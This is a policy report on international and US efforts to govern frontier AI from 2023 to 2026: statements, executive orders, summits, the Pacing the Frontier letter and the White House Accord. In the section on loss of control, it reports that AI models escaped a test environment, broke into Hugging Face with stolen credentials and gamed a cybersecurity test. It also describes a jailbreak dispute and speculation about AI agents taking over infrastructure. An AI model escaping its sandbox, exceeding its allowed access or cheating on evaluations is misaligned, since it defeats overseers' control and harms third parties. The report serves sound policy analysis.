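# International action plans for AI safety: what governments have agreed and what an effective plan would contain

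## The 2023 extinction-risk statement and why governments have to coordinate

Since 2023, governments have tried to coordinate on AI safety by agreeing on how companies and states should build, test and release frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their efforts include summits, shared testing, technical standards, United Nations bodies and talks between the United States and China. Almost nothing they have produced requires anyone to limit AI development.

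On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk, the best-known expression of the worry behind these efforts. The statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers kept the text short to start a discussion.

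The statement's signatories drew more notice than its wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Time wrote that their companies were widely seen as the three at the cutting edge of AI. Meta's leaders did not sign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, did. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

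The signatories endorsed two claims: that AI could cause human extinction, and that reducing this risk should be a "global priority" alongside preventing nuclear war. They gave no probability or date, proposed no mechanism, accepted no duty, and did not say whether the priority was for parliaments, laboratories or the United Nations. This vagueness probably explains why such a broad range of people signed. The wording was acceptable to Amodei, who signed it and later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI down had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. It could also have been signed by someone who wanted an immediate halt.

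### The risks, and why one state cannot contain them

The word "extinction" refers to two kinds of danger. One is misuse, in which people use a capable model to do harm. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics in a list of dangers he sent to reporters. There was already some evidence for this concern. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, pointed to systems that had reinvented dangerous chemicals and to others that could search software for weaknesses and write malware that keeps changing its form.

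Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. In 2023 this was a forecast, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed something close to a small real case, described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Two of its models broke out of a closed test environment, found an unknown software flaw that let them onto the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did this to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI was still able to shut its research model down afterwards, so the episode falls short of the full definition. Amodei worries that a group of more capable agents with the same disposition could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within six to twelve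 months of his writing in September 2026, though this is one executive's guess.

A government can license every developer in its country and still be exposed to all of these risks, because its residents can use foreign models over the internet, and malware and pathogens cross borders. Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail even within the country that adopts it. They also cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to reach today would cost about $1 million in four years, and harm could come from more places. Countries with no leading developer share the damage but have no say over the precautions. Economists call this an externality, because whoever takes the risk does not bear all of the harm. The Hugging Face case is a small example,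 since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's testing.

Competition makes the problem worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each choose between a careful pace and a fast one. Going fast wins the market if the rival is careful and avoids losing it if the rival is fast, so both go fast and run a risk that neither would have picked. A law in one country changes this calculation only for developers there, and governments then face the same dilemma with each other.

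The label fits only while each side would rather win the race than slow down together. A government convinced that the winner would lose control of its own system has no reason to outrun a careful rival. It lacks assurance that the rival is being careful, which is a different problem and perhaps an easier one to solve.

People also disagree about whether competition only lowers safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good safety practices attract recruits and customers, and that rivals then copy those practices. His evidence is mostly Anthropic's own hiring, and he also asks for legal limits on speed in the same essay, which suggests that competition alone doesn't raise standards enough.

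### Instruments, from a statement to a treaty

The simplest way to distinguish the available instruments is by what happens to someone who breaks one. Nothing happens to someone who ignores a statement, such as the one from 2023, because it imposes no obligations.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent. The accord is a voluntary public promise that no law enforces, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later.

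Technical standards are published specifications of how to do, measure or document something. Two international standards bodies issued ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. The standard is voluntary, but it can become very hard to avoid once a customer, an insurer or a legislature requires it.

Regulators and courts enforce national laws and can impose fines. The European Union's AI Act has this kind of enforcement in all the member states. In the United States, much of the binding law on frontier AI comes from individual states. State legislators want more of it, and the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of AI agents hacking real companies as a "warning shot".

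A treaty creates duties between states under international law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable a model may become. The ranking from weak to strong therefore reflects only legal form. A strict domestic law can require far more than a treaty, though only of the few companies within its reach.

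### What an international body could do

Agreements usually need an organisation to run them. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions such bodies might perform. Four concern the technology: doing safety research, building agreement on risks and benefits, developing frontier AI jointly, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting them, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as advanced chips. They also outlined four institutions, each with a precedent.

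A commission modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would build scientific consensus, but it would have little research to summarise. One climate assessment drew on 14,000 papers and 234 scientists from 66 countries. In 2023, there was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI. Political appointees could also distort the commission's findings.

The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency are the precedents for rules and monitoring. Monitoring can range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres, but stricter monitoring is harder to get states to accept. Governments could press other states to join by refusing AI products from uncertified countries, just as they refuse flights from countries that lack the aviation body's certification. The group mainly doubts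 that this approach would be fast enough, because standards bodies work slowly and a leading AI model is outdated and widely available a year later.

A third institution would share the benefits of AI, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with medicines, and could offer access to safe, powerful models as a reward for accepting the rules. But a general-purpose model that can repair security holes can also exploit them. Finally, a joint research project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN would work on safety methods. It would depend on companies for access to their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from where those models are built.

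When Ho and colleagues compared this list with what existed in 2023, they found early consensus-building at the OECD, the G7 and a few other bodies, some standard-setting, and little oversight or certification. The only strongly enforced function was control of inputs, through American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that kept certain chips and chip-making machines from China. Those three countries imposed the controls on China without its agreement.

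### The charge of distraction and self-interest

Critics of the 2023 statement made two complaints. The first was that headlines about extinction drew legislators' attention away from the people being hurt by AI systems, which were already producing biased decisions and convincing falsehoods. The second was that AI companies had a self-interested motive, because a company that describes its product as a possible threat to humanity also advertises its power and can expect rules that large firms will find easier to meet than small ones. Amodei concedes in his September 2026 essay that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself.

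The reply to the first complaint was that governments should address both present harms and extinction risk. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, and named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. His remarks are evidence against the idea that the signatories denied present harms. They don't show whether legislators have enough attention for both, which is an empirical question.

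The climate scientists and epidemiologists who signed the statement had no AI product to sell, so self-interest cannot explain all the signatures, though it might explain those of company executives. The executives gave up nothing by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of sincerity. A better test is whether they later backed rules that would bind their own companies.

### Later appeals, and the July 2026 statement

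Some of the sharper appeals came from people other than company executives. In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists loss of control, possibly ending in extinction, among the dangers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The letter drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

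Company heads were slower to back a concrete legal duty. In June 2026, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI backed a law that would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders, as The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons* (2026) reported. That duty would fall on the DNA industry rather than on their own.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July 2026. Its subject is automated AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced the text in full, and the argument runs in four steps:

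- The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control.
- Society may need the option to buy time.
- Competition keeps every company and every country from slowing down alone.
- The tools for slowing down together do not exist.

The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

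Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign. The launch-day list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August, Willison quoted a total of 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies. According to figures that thezvi passed on, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. xAI was missing.

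Unlike the 2023 statement, this text has an addressee, a cause (competition) and a request, but it still places no duty on its signatories or their employers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he knew wanted the ability to pause rather than an actual pause. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that the mechanisms for pacing remained undefined. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism thezvi quotes at length, complained that the text understated the danger, because a phrase like "emerging risks" lets the public think of a few escaped models while many signatories have the end of humanity in mind. These criticisms are fair, but a blunter text would probably have lost many of the senior names, as the 2023 organisers seem to have understood.

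In the autumn, the proposals began to cover the companies themselves. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and called for coordination first among democracies and then with authoritarian states. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time without costing developers their commercial advantage, a position that critics of the industry's motives would largely expect from him. On 30 November he proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that their plan would require developers to have safeguards in place before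 each increase in capability.

The executives have moved some way since 2023 toward accepting rules on themselves, though mostly on paper. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that domestic limits would fall short even if Congress enacted them. Lifland argues that making the risk very small takes many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Anyone who thinks the safety problem needs only an extra year or two, as Amodei suggests, can have much more faith in national action. A good part of the disagreement over international agreements is therefore about how much extra time safety requires.

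The July signatories appealed to the US government, which had given them little encouragement. Five months earlier, at the New Delhi summit, its delegation had promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In June Trump signed an order that only asked companies for early access to their models and set a voluntary review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Yet in September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

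### Main events, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Kind of instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes the Statement on AI Risk | Statement |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | National rule |
| 1–2 November 2023 | First AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain | Statement |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit; 16 companies make safety promises | Voluntary commitment |
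| 4 June 2024 | AI company employees publish *A Right to Warn* | Statement |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Law |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature | Treaty |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump repeals the 2023 executive order | National rule withdrawn |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit; the US and Britain decline to sign its declaration | Statement |
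| 26 July 2025 | China publishes its action plan for global AI governance | Statement |
| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI | UN resolution |
| 22 September 2025 | Scientists and politicians call for AI "red lines" | Statement |
| 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on superintelligence | Statement |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit; the US delegation rejects global governance | Statement |
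| 2 June 2026 | US order asks companies for early access to new models | Voluntary commitment |
| 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Statement |
| September 2026 | US takes steps towards an AI incident hotline with China | Bilateral arrangement |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary commitment |
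| 30 November 2026 | Heads of OpenAI and Anthropic separately propose limits on frontier AI | Statement |

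## The US executive order of 2023, its repeal, and the case for national control

An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the Statement on AI Risk. The order ran to 110 pages, the longest ever according to Brookings, and much of it dealt with hiring, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The provisions on frontier AI fill only a few pages, but for almost fifteen months they were the closest thing the United States had to a federal law on frontier AI.

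### What the 2023 order required

A president cannot invent new duties for companies, so Biden relied on powers that Congress had already granted. The main one was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring companies to report:

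- any current or planned training of a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that someone could turn to serious harm, and how the company protects the training from attack;
- who owns and holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company secures them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company did about them;
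- the location and total power of any very large computing cluster.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

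The order set a threshold for training compute, above which the rule applied. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because biological models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. A cluster counted as very large if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about twelve days, so the cluster threshold and the general model threshold covered roughly the same companies. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer knows the figure before training starts, and the Commerce Department could change the threshold as the technology developed.

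A second set of rules, based on emergency economic powers, would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. By January 2024 the reporting duty for developers was in force and the cloud rule was still a proposal, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024).

These provisions gave the government information but no power to stop a training run or a release. NIST's other tasks, most of them due within 270 days, were also preparatory. The agency had to extend its existing framework for managing AI risk to generative AI, write practices for secure development, and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

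Section 11 of the order directed the State Department to lead work on "a strong international framework" for AI, partly by urging allies to back voluntary commitments like those American companies had already made. The Commerce Department was to plan a joint effort with allies on technical standards, and Homeland Security was to do the same for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The section proposed no treaty or new international body. The United States would write its own rules first and then persuade other countries to adopt compatible ones.

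### What agencies had done, and what outlived the order

On the order's first anniversary, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due so far on schedule. The administration was assessing its own work a week before an election, but several of the results are concrete. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* records that developers had reported red-team results, training plans and computing clusters, and that the department had proposed making such reports quarterly. The department had also set up the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with leading companies, and finished testing one new advanced model before its release.

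Abroad, the administration sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI that passed unanimously, with China among more than a hundred co-sponsors. It signed the Council of Europe's convention and announced a network of national AI safety institutes.

In July 2024, Axios (2024) predicted that a Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal once agencies had completed most of its tasks. President Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, in an order that cancelled a list of his predecessor's measures. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

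The compulsory reporting ended with the order. The surviving parts were mostly organisations, agreements and funding conditions. The AI Safety Institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mandate centred on national security. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) notes that a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders still applies to federally funded life-science research. Axios was therefore wrong about the repeal but partly right about the completed work, some of which the next administration found useful.

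### The Action Plan and its international pillar

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out the new policy, on the premise that the country is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan has 103 recommendations under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to the Wilson Center's summary, its strategy assumes that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The United States would then gain influence by selling the technology and have much less need to negotiate over it.

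The third pillar follows from that. An accompanying White House order has the Commerce Secretary choose "priority AI export packages" and gives them preferred access to federal financing. The government also seeks partners through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. By late August 2026 the export programme had received 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any package it had chosen. Across the whole plan, the Wilson Center counted seven recommendations with a finished public result, 54 partly carried out, nine in progress and 33 that nobody outside government could verify.

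The administration also moved against AI regulation by individual states. An executive order in December 2025 set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge, and the Justice Department created a task force to fight them in court. The preference for national control therefore excludes state rules as well as international ones.

### The order of June 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become good enough at finding software flaws to worry a government that disliked regulation. The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it over fears for American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump signed a softer version on 2 June.

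The central section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out three steps. First, agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the release to these partners, which is earlier than the public release date that several news reports used. The section also specifies that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or pre-clearance.

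Since 2023, the trigger has moved from compute to measured capability, which is closer to what matters. But nobody outside the classified process can see the threshold, and it covers only one kind of danger. It omits biological weapons and self-copying, both of which the 2023 order named. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security.

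The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the scheme, though voluntary, creates a lasting government system for testing models before release. Ten days after the signing, the government showed that it could control a model without the scheme.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It shared a stronger related model, Mythos 5, only with selected technology and security firms and US agencies, because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

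At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, and US law also treats sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The directive required Anthropic to block access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone.

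The government did not publish the directive, and most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic, the company affected. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials believed they had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. By the company's account, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and it exposed a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test the safeguards before launch.

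The German Marshall Fund describes the jailbreak as more serious, saying it could have let the model help with cyberattacks, and the Wilson Center reports that Anthropic's own partners raised the alarm. Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that screen for misuse, to block the technique. It did so either because there was a problem worth fixing or because it had to in order to end the dispute, and the public evidence doesn't settle which.

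In a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that exporting the models "no longer required" a licence. Mythos 5 returned that day for a limited group of approved US organisations, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Within a week of the directive, more than a hundred senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift it. G7 leaders met at Evian in France at about the same time, with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as guests. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the Europeans there did not discuss the directive with Trump and that nothing conclusive came of the meeting. It also connects the episode to growing pressure for "AI sovereignty", citing a European Commission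 package on home-grown technology and a British industry plan for a fully sovereign frontier model. Projects of that size take longer than two weeks to prepare, so the cut-off probably strengthened a movement that already existed.

### The White House Accord

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments or into other people's systems. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. The name reflects another order he signed that day, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.

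The accord is two pages long and, as Mascellino sets out, asks for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
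- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" in time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The article also noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

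The outside audit is an addition for any company that lacked one. The weakness of these four layers is that the reports go to the company's own board, whereas under the 2023 order they went to the government.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Order of 2 June 2026 | White House Accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Training above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | A classified score for cyber capability | Training or deploying a frontier model |
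| What the company does | Reports training plans, security and red-team results | May offer early access for up to 30 days | Sets up controls, internal checks, an outside audit and a board committee |
| Who learns the results | Commerce Department | NSA and other agencies | The company's board |
| Legal force | Binding on companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Status in early December 2026 | Repealed January 2025 | In force | In effect |

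### The US government's case

The administration accepts in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) that growing AI capabilities raise new security problems and that government and industry must act on them together. The dispute is over who should act. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concerns about AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", or to put it under a "new global governance structure". *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026) reports that he instead offered allies a share in the benefits.

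Four arguments support this position. The first is that national authorities can act quickly. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 came out, which no international body could have done. Even the German Marshall Fund, which wants much closer coordination among allies, considers existing multilateral export-control groups too slow for AI because they decide by consensus and update their lists slowly.

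National authorities can also be held accountable. Voters can remove a president, Congress can hold hearings and courts can strike down rules, while officials of a new world agency would be several steps removed from any voter. Many of the leading developers are American, so the United States can regulate them without other countries' consent.

The last argument is that if the United States leads, any common limit would hold it back more than it would hold back China, and a new body would give China a say over American companies. On the day of the accord, a week after the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, Trump said bluntly, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading." He also said that there would be a winner and a loser, with no second place.

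The US government, which chairs the G20 group of major economies this year, took the same position there. A White House official said the United States would press members not to create new institutions for governing AI, ahead of a ministerial meeting that opened in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September. Stan (2026) observed in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that this was a procedural move, because it prevents the creation of bodies that might later write rules. Canada had signalled that it would argue for giving more weight to public trust and safety.

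All G20 members then agreed to a statement containing the Carolina principles for emerging technology. The principles call on governments to fund basic research, help turn discoveries into products and encourage people to adopt them, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). On regulation, they recommend using each sector's existing rules where appropriate and adding new ones only for "novel considerations". Kratsios gave drone delivery as an example, because aviation rules were not written with it in mind.

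A government that thinks frontier AI is novel can sign this and still regulate it heavily, which may help explain the consensus. The G20 cannot force anyone to comply. Its leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14–15 December 2026. Britain, which takes over the chair next year, wants a single set of global safety standards.

### How well the case holds up

Durability is the weakest part of the case for national control. A president ended the only binding federal duty on frontier developers with one signature, and the June 2026 scheme could end the same way. This is partly democratic accountability, since voters chose a president who had a different policy. But an ally or a company that plans around American rules can count on them only until the next inauguration. A statute would last longer. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office published legal powers to demand information and evaluate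 general-purpose models, and no single official can withdraw them. The repeal is therefore an argument against governing by executive order more than against national control. Congress could pass a statute, but in July 2026 the only measures the Congressional Research Service could list that would require testing before release were bills and drafts.

The June episode also weakens the claim that national control is accountable. Officials cut off a model used by hundreds of millions of people in an unpublished letter, using criteria that outsiders could not check. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. The problem is worse for foreign users, who have no vote in the United States. The EU had negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency with a company, and the US government then cut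 off that access.

For those eighteen days, national control also caused the harm that Washington expects from international bodies, because it held back an American product while competitors could keep selling theirs. The German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 could, and the American controls could not restrict them. Such a short episode is weak evidence of lasting damage, but it gave customers abroad a reason to keep a second supplier.

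Defenders of the American approach rightly point out that voluntary national arrangements produced testing without a treaty. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3. There is also some evidence of self-restraint, since OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord.

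This kind of testing has gaps that more funding would not close. CAISI can test a Chinese model once it is available, but it cannot control how the developer trains the model or whether it is released. The Wilson Center found no public record of how US agencies use the results. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover other frontier companies or provide for publishing the test results. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June scheme will miss models if major developers decline to take part.

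## The case for building up through summits and voluntary commitments

Gradualists accept that frontier AI may need binding international rules, but they doubt that governments can begin with them. Governments that disagree about what AI can do will not agree on how to limit it, so they first need a common account of the facts. Then governments and companies can make promises small enough that nobody loses much by signing. Keeping even small promises takes officials who know their counterparts abroad, testers who have compared methods, and companies that have written down how they manage risk. Those people and documents are then in place when someone proposes a binding rule. A legislature can require what companies already do, which usually meets less resistance than requiring something new.

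Yoshua Bengio took this view when sixteen companies made safety promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, he called them "an important step forward" towards international governance and said other regulatory measures would obviously need to accompany them.

Nuclear energy offers a precedent for this gradual approach. At Geneva in 1955, scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared technical knowledge about atomic energy before their governments had agreed on any limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, thirteen years after Geneva. Protection of the ozone layer went much faster. States signed a convention in 1985 that required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and a protocol with binding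 cuts followed in 1987. A gradual approach can work, but these precedents give little idea of how long it would take for AI.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration imposed no duties, and its main achievement was that both the United States and China signed it. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report. In a smaller session without China, governments and leading companies agreed that states should help test new models before release.

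The Seoul summit, on 21–22 May 2024, built on this. Ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to the network of AI safety institutes. Twenty-seven nations and the EU, but not China, agreed to work together to identify the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*). Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most specific promises from any summit in the series.

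France then shifted the summits' focus. It called its summit of 10–11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains that President Macron wanted to convey optimism about adopting AI. DW (2025) reported that the closing statement called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has at least 58 countries, including China and India.

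The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A British government spokesman complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions about national security, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Wildeford points out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had signed at Bletchley Park, did not sign in Paris either.

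The Paris summit also damaged the gradualist method. The Seoul companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the summit, but the programme included no follow-up with them, as RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* points out. Participants had to organise their own presentations on the frameworks in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The governments that had received the promise did not check whether the companies had kept it, and a deadline creates pressure only if someone checks when it arrives.

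The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, continued in the new direction. India called it the AI Impact Summit and organised the agenda under seven themes called chakras. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which describes itself as an independent non-profit dedicated to preventing major AI risks (CeSIA, 2025), headlined its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The newsletter mentions a workshop on defining unacceptable AI risks, but this was a side event that CeSIA helped to organise. The US delegation rejected global governance at this summit.

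The summits after Seoul called for smaller commitments than Seoul had, and the United States withdrew from even those. This suggests that small promises do not naturally lead to larger ones.

### The Hiroshima code and the Evian meeting

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, ran a parallel effort that was disrupted less by changes of host. It began the Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship, and that October issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's eleven actions include testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, securing model weights and reporting publicly on capabilities and limits.

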